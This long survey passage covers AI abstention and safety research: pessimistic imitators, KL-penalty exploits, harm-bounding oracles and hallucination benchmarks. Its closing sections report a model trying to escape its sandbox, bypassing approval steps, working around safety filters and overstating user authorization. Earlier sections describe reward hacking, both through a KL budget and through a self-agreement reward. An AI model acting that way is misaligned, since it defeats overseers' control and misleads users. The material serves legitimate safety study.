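Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for environments that never restart. It considers the most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if three models give "left" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and "right" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the imitator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator what to do, so it asks more often when the models disagree.

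In one test, an imitator learned from a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The agent chooses four features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants a particular mix of choices over time. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly do not fit that mix. The imitator began with 3^12, or about 531,000, possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About five-eighths of the steps involved no client request, so it asked for help on about 4 percent of the requests.

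This performance was far better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the imitator's lifetime. With this test's settings and equally likely models, that limit is about 2 × 10^50. The test was also favourable because the correct model of the travel agent was on the list from the start.

### How an open-minded imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

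Developers of language models have a cheaper way of keeping an agent close to human behaviour. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalizing departures from the base model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent that gives action a the probability π(a) and a base model that gives it b(a), it is

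KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/b(a)),

measured in units called nats. If the base model gives some behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000, always behaving that way costs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the base model gives it zero probability, the cost is infinite.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection fails when the base model only approximates the trusted people. Suppose the people would never press a certain button, but a careful imitator with limited data assigns a 1 percent probability to pressing it. The imitator still predicts the people well, with a divergence from them of only 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button is within a moderate budget, at 4.6 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

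The problem is worst in new situations, where the imitator has the least evidence about what people would do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability. For each model, there is another that acts identically until some event E, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, the imitator cannot tell the two apart from its data. The same construction made Cohen and Hutter's agent safe, because a pessimistic planner avoids E if one of its models predicts disaster there. But an imitator that averages its models gives some probability to reward-seeking after E, which a reinforcement learning agent can exploit.

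Theorem 1 bounds the cost. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that computes something, U for the reward function, and ξ for the probability that the imitator assigns to the history so far. For any reward v below the maximum, once an unprecedented event E occurs there is a policy that earns more than v and whose divergence from the imitator is less than

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)]/log 2,

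where d is a small constant. (The proof supports a slightly tighter figure of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per bit of program.) If the quantities in the brackets add up to 20 bits, a budget of 14 nats is enough to switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking for good. The demonstrators' own safety does not enter into the formula.

Extra training data helps very little. It can only make the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

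They looked for similar behaviour in Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

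The agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to lead to an empty reply, which earned a neutral rating of 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used little, because the base model assigned a high probability to further silence once the conversation was silent. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

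A divergence budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty lines, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore pay attention to total divergence rather than divergence per token.

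GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the agent named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The experiment shows the central step of the argument, in which an agent incurs a penalty once to enter a simple pattern that the base model then continues with almost no further penalty. It did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. Silence is also far from a catastrophe, and Mixtral is not the ideal imitator described in the theorem.

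The proposed fix is to use the pessimistic imitator from the restaurant test as the base model. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If three plausible models of the demonstrator give the button probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 percent, an ordinary imitator averages them to about 1 percent, but the pessimistic one uses 0, which makes the penalty for pressing the button infinite. As long as the true demonstrator is among the models considered, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a given budget of this imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the demonstrator.

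The models may sometimes disagree so much that no action fits within the budget, and the agent then has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for language models. An ensemble might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Ensembles of reward models have already failed when all their members shared an error.

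### Putting a limit on the probability of harm

A separate component could instead check each action before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct, though it is not known which. An action can go ahead if the highest estimate of harm from any theory is acceptably low, because the correct theory's estimate can be no higher. A majority vote on whether the action is dangerous could overrule the correct theory.

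If every conceivable theory were included, relying on the one that predicts the highest probability of harm would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore account for plausibility by multiplying each theory's probability given the data by the probability of harm it predicts. They use the prediction of the theory with the highest product as the limit.

| Theory | Predicted harm | Probability early on | Product | Probability later | Product |
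|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 70% | 0.007 | 98% | 0.0098 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.060 | 1.5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.5% | 0.0045 |

Early on, theory C has the highest product, so the limit is 90 percent, far above the average prediction of about 16 percent. A system that rejects risks above 5 percent would block the action. Later, theory A has the highest product and the limit falls to 1 percent.

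This limit is correct if A is true. If C is true and the data happened to be misleading, the real risk is 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that with i.i.d. data and a true theory on the list, the limit is valid from some number of observations onward, but the theorem does not give that number. They also study data that are not i.i.d., which matter more for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. In general, a limit that is more likely to be valid is also looser. The method also needs data about what counts as harm, and an agent might tamper with the records so that harm never appears in them.

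*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a design called Scientist AI. Its central part is a Predictor trained to estimate the probability of statements without being rewarded for the effects of its answers. The training data distinguish facts from claims that somebody made, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating their aims. Separate code uses the Predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer or blocking an action when the estimated harm exceeds the expected harm of abstaining by too much.

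The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If abstaining carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and acting a risk of 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the action. The comparison accounts for the possibility that doing nothing is also harmful. But the guardrail depends on the Predictor's estimate, which is meant to average over theories, so the guardrail would be less cautious about theory C than the 2024 method is.

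The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that hides harm to bring about some outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in its training rewards this. If a disaster required 40 underestimates, each with an independent probability of one in ten, the probability of all 40 occurring would be 10^−40. The theorem relies on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are, and the paper gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished algorithm.

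The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people. So even with an honest Predictor, the guardrail could miss a completely new poison, as Byrnes's vetoes could.

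## Language models that say "I don't know"

Chat assistants built on language models are the largest practical test of abstention, because people ask them about almost anything and nobody checks most of the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

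In that case the model lacked a fact. Sometimes the question is incomplete, as when someone writes that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for their dog and asks how much to give her. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which medical knowledge can't supply. A model may also have all the information it needs but lack the ability to do the task. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

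A language model that lacks a fact can look it up, one given an incomplete question should ask for the missing detail, and one given a task beyond its competence should pass it to a person or another program. The KWIK framework fits only some of these cases, because it assumes that every input has a correct output, which the learner can observe after abstaining. If a question about the dose of a drug for a dog omits the dog's weight, there is no correct dose to observe.

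### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Developers first train a language model to imitate a large collection of text, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements originate in the first stage, and that they persist through the second because of how developers grade models.

Their argument about the first stage turns a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test cases are half valid statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

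rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and is usually small after the first stage. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of its test cases, the model will therefore generate false statements at least about 20 percent of the time.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after the first stage. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a completely new fact will come up.

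KWIK theory puts an upper limit on errors, while these results put a lower limit on the errors of models that imitate text well. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless as an imitation of text. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks a fact, so Kalai and colleagues had to explain why it often doesn't.

Their explanation is that most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is still better than nothing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for abstaining, with the threshold t stated in the instructions. A model with confidence c then has an expected score of

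c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

so answering pays only when c is above t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

| Confidence | No penalty | t = 0.5, error costs 1 | t = 0.75, error costs 3 | t = 0.9, error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
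| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

This is Chow's rule from 1970 written as an exam score. Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to adopt it, because they think a few specialized tests for false statements cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. But the penalty only helps a model whose confidence is accurate. At t = 0.75, a model that is 80 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time will answer, because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per question. It will actually lose an average of 0.6.

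### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, omit necessary details or leave the user's intent unclear. The researchers made unanswerable versions of three mathematics and science tests by deleting everything in each problem before the final question, so a word problem might be reduced to "How many apples are left?"

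They measured how often a model abstained when it should have. A clarifying question or a clear expression of uncertainty counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels for 88 percent of a sample, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on one medical dataset. Larger models were hardly any better, even though the Llama models compared ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models were usually right when they abstained, so their main fault was answering when they should have abstained.

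Kirichenko and colleagues expected models trained to reason step by step to do better, since working through a problem should reveal that something is missing. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that reasoning training had reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Given a problem with a missing number, a reasoning model often invented the number and carried on. Letting one of these models reason longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

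The likely cause is the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching an answer that a program can check, so the model gets no reward for admitting uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of post-training. Early stages improved abstention in most situations, though not when details were missing, and the stage that rewarded checkable answers reduced it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the incentive remains wherever training rewards only correct answers.

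Some models appear to detect the problem and answer anyway. The reasoning models' written steps often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

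Detailed instructions about when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions can correct the underlying weakness.

### Training a model to decline

One training method has the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward can then be

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

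where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time. If it always states 0.6, its average reward is 0.36, but if it always claims certainty, its average reward is only 0.2. Distinguishing easy questions from hard ones raises the reward further. If half the questions have a 90 percent chance of a right answer and half have a 30 percent chance, stating these figures earns an average of 0.45. A system can then abstain whenever the stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

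*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) measures what a model can answer before training it further. It samples five answers from the model to each training question and calculates the share that are correct, K. Each question has a weight of (5K + 1)/6 in training, so a question with five correct answers counts six times as much as one with none. If all five answers are wrong, a special "I don't know" marker follows the correct answer in the training example. After training, the model answers every question and adds the marker when it is likely to be wrong. Users can treat marked answers as abstentions.

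A small Llama model trained this way on general-knowledge questions wrongly marked only 11 percent of its correct answers, compared with 50 percent for R-Tuning, an earlier method. However, the published rates also imply how often each model abstained and how often its remaining answers were wrong.

| Training method | Marked "I don't know" | Correct, unmarked | Wrong, unmarked | Error rate among unmarked answers |
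|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| R-Tuning | 78% | 15% | 7% | 33% |
| Knowledge-weighted | 43% | 26% | 31% | 54% |

More than half the answers that the knowledge-weighted model left unmarked were still wrong. With no penalty for errors, ordinary fine-tuning scores best. With a penalty of 1 point per error, R-Tuning scores 8 points per 100 questions, the knowledge-weighted model −4 and ordinary fine-tuning −38. The knowledge-weighted model scores best only when the penalty is between about 0.1 and 0.5 points.

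In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) train models to recognize which tasks they can do. A model generates tasks meant to be feasible or infeasible for it, then classifies each one eight times. Its reward is the share of classifications that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, a Llama model's accuracy on a test of how consistently it classified its own tasks rose from 33.6 to 43.0 percent. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 percent on an outside collection of answerable and unanswerable questions.

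The reward measures agreement, so a model that is consistently wrong about its abilities gets the maximum reward. The models also learned to exploit the reward by generating trivially easy or needlessly complicated tasks, and by using phrases that made all eight judgements agree. For instance, a text-only model will always judge that it can't generate an image. Kale and Dhami had to add filters to remove such tasks, along with repetitive or garbled ones.

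A model can also give up partway through a problem. *Knowing When to Quit*, by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. The model should stop as soon as its chance of eventually answering correctly falls below r. The exam score has the same threshold, because subtracting r from each reward and dividing by 1 − r gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −r/(1 − r) for an error.

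If the chance of success is known exactly, stopping this way is never worse than always finishing. In practice, a small additional network estimates that chance from the model's internal activations. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on olympiad mathematics problems. The Phi-3 model got 16 percent right when it answered every problem. When it abstained on 90 percent, 64 percent of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34 percent for the best alternative method. Per 100 problems, it went from 16 right and 84 wrong answers to about 6 right and 4 wrong. A stronger model, Qwen2.5, went from 43 right and 57 wrong to about 9 right and 1 wrong.

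### How the leading models score

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that models answer without searching the web. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and an abstention counts as 0. This corresponds to t = 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, the best score was 4.8.

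Eleven months later, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model was wrong rather than partly right or abstaining. It is 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures are enough to work out the rest for two of the models:

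| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but more than four times as many wrong ones. It would have the higher score if an error cost less than about half a point. At the stricter threshold of t = 0.75, it would barely break even. (Safety filters can pass some questions to a different Claude model, so its results are not entirely its own. With the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this happened on 9 percent of questions.)

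A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading on its own. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, but its net score is not among the top three. It must therefore have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and abstained or been only partly right on about half or more. A model's net score can also improve while it guesses more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent.

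Developers' own tests show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, reports a net score of 57 on the test's public questions. The model abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between public and private questions across 86 models, so public questions probably don't explain why this score is higher than Fable 5.1's 46. The removal of easy questions is a more likely reason. Neither set of results covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

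### What carries over from the formal theory

The threshold rule applies unchanged to language models. The statistical guarantee for selective classifiers also applies, provided that later questions come from the same source as the test questions.

The guarantees for individual answers do not carry over to language models. Unlike the shelf thresholds, the rules that fit a model's training text are too numerous to list, and nobody can show that the true one is among them. Repeated sampling is a rough substitute for listing them, but all the samples come from one set of weights, so a model that has learned a false birthday may give it five times out of five. During training, the correct answer exposes the mistake, but a user with a new question has no correct answer to check against. The model also learns its confidence from data, so its confidence can be wrong in the same unfamiliar cases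 as its answers. No theorem limits how many wrong answers it will give in those cases.

Evidence about distribution shift is mixed. In *KnowRL*, training a model on its own tasks improved its results on outside questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports better expressions of uncertainty on datasets unlike its training data, and the estimator in *Knowing When to Quit* also worked on problems from a different collection. However, no model can avoid the shift that comes with time. *AbstentionBench* includes questions whose correct answers changed after a model's training ended. More accurate models tended to abstain less on these questions, since a model that had learned the old answer well had little to indicate that it was out of date.

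### When an agent should ask

An agent that books travel or edits software can ask its user a question and then finish the job, so it should ask more readily than it would under exam scoring. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and asking a question deducts 0.05 for the user's time. Acting without asking, with confidence c, has an expected value of c − 3(1 − c), while asking first is worth 0.95 if the user knows the answer. The agent should therefore act without asking only when c is above 98.75 percent. Under the exam rule with the same penalty, the threshold would be 75 percent.

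*AbstentionBench* counts a clarifying question as a success, and models' poor results on its incomplete questions suggest that they ask too rarely. But it tests only single responses, and a model that takes actions has other ways to avoid asking. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 included tasks that were impossible unless the model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. In some cases the model tried to break out instead, about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5, but it never succeeded.

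Mythos 5.1 was also slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval. In Anthropic's internal use, it occasionally worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and all were attempts to complete the user's task.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into written descriptions, mostly on an early version of the model and on transcripts already flagged as concerning. In some transcripts, the model took a consequential step nobody had requested, while the description indicated that the user had approved it. An agent that treats approval as already given would have no reason to ask for it.
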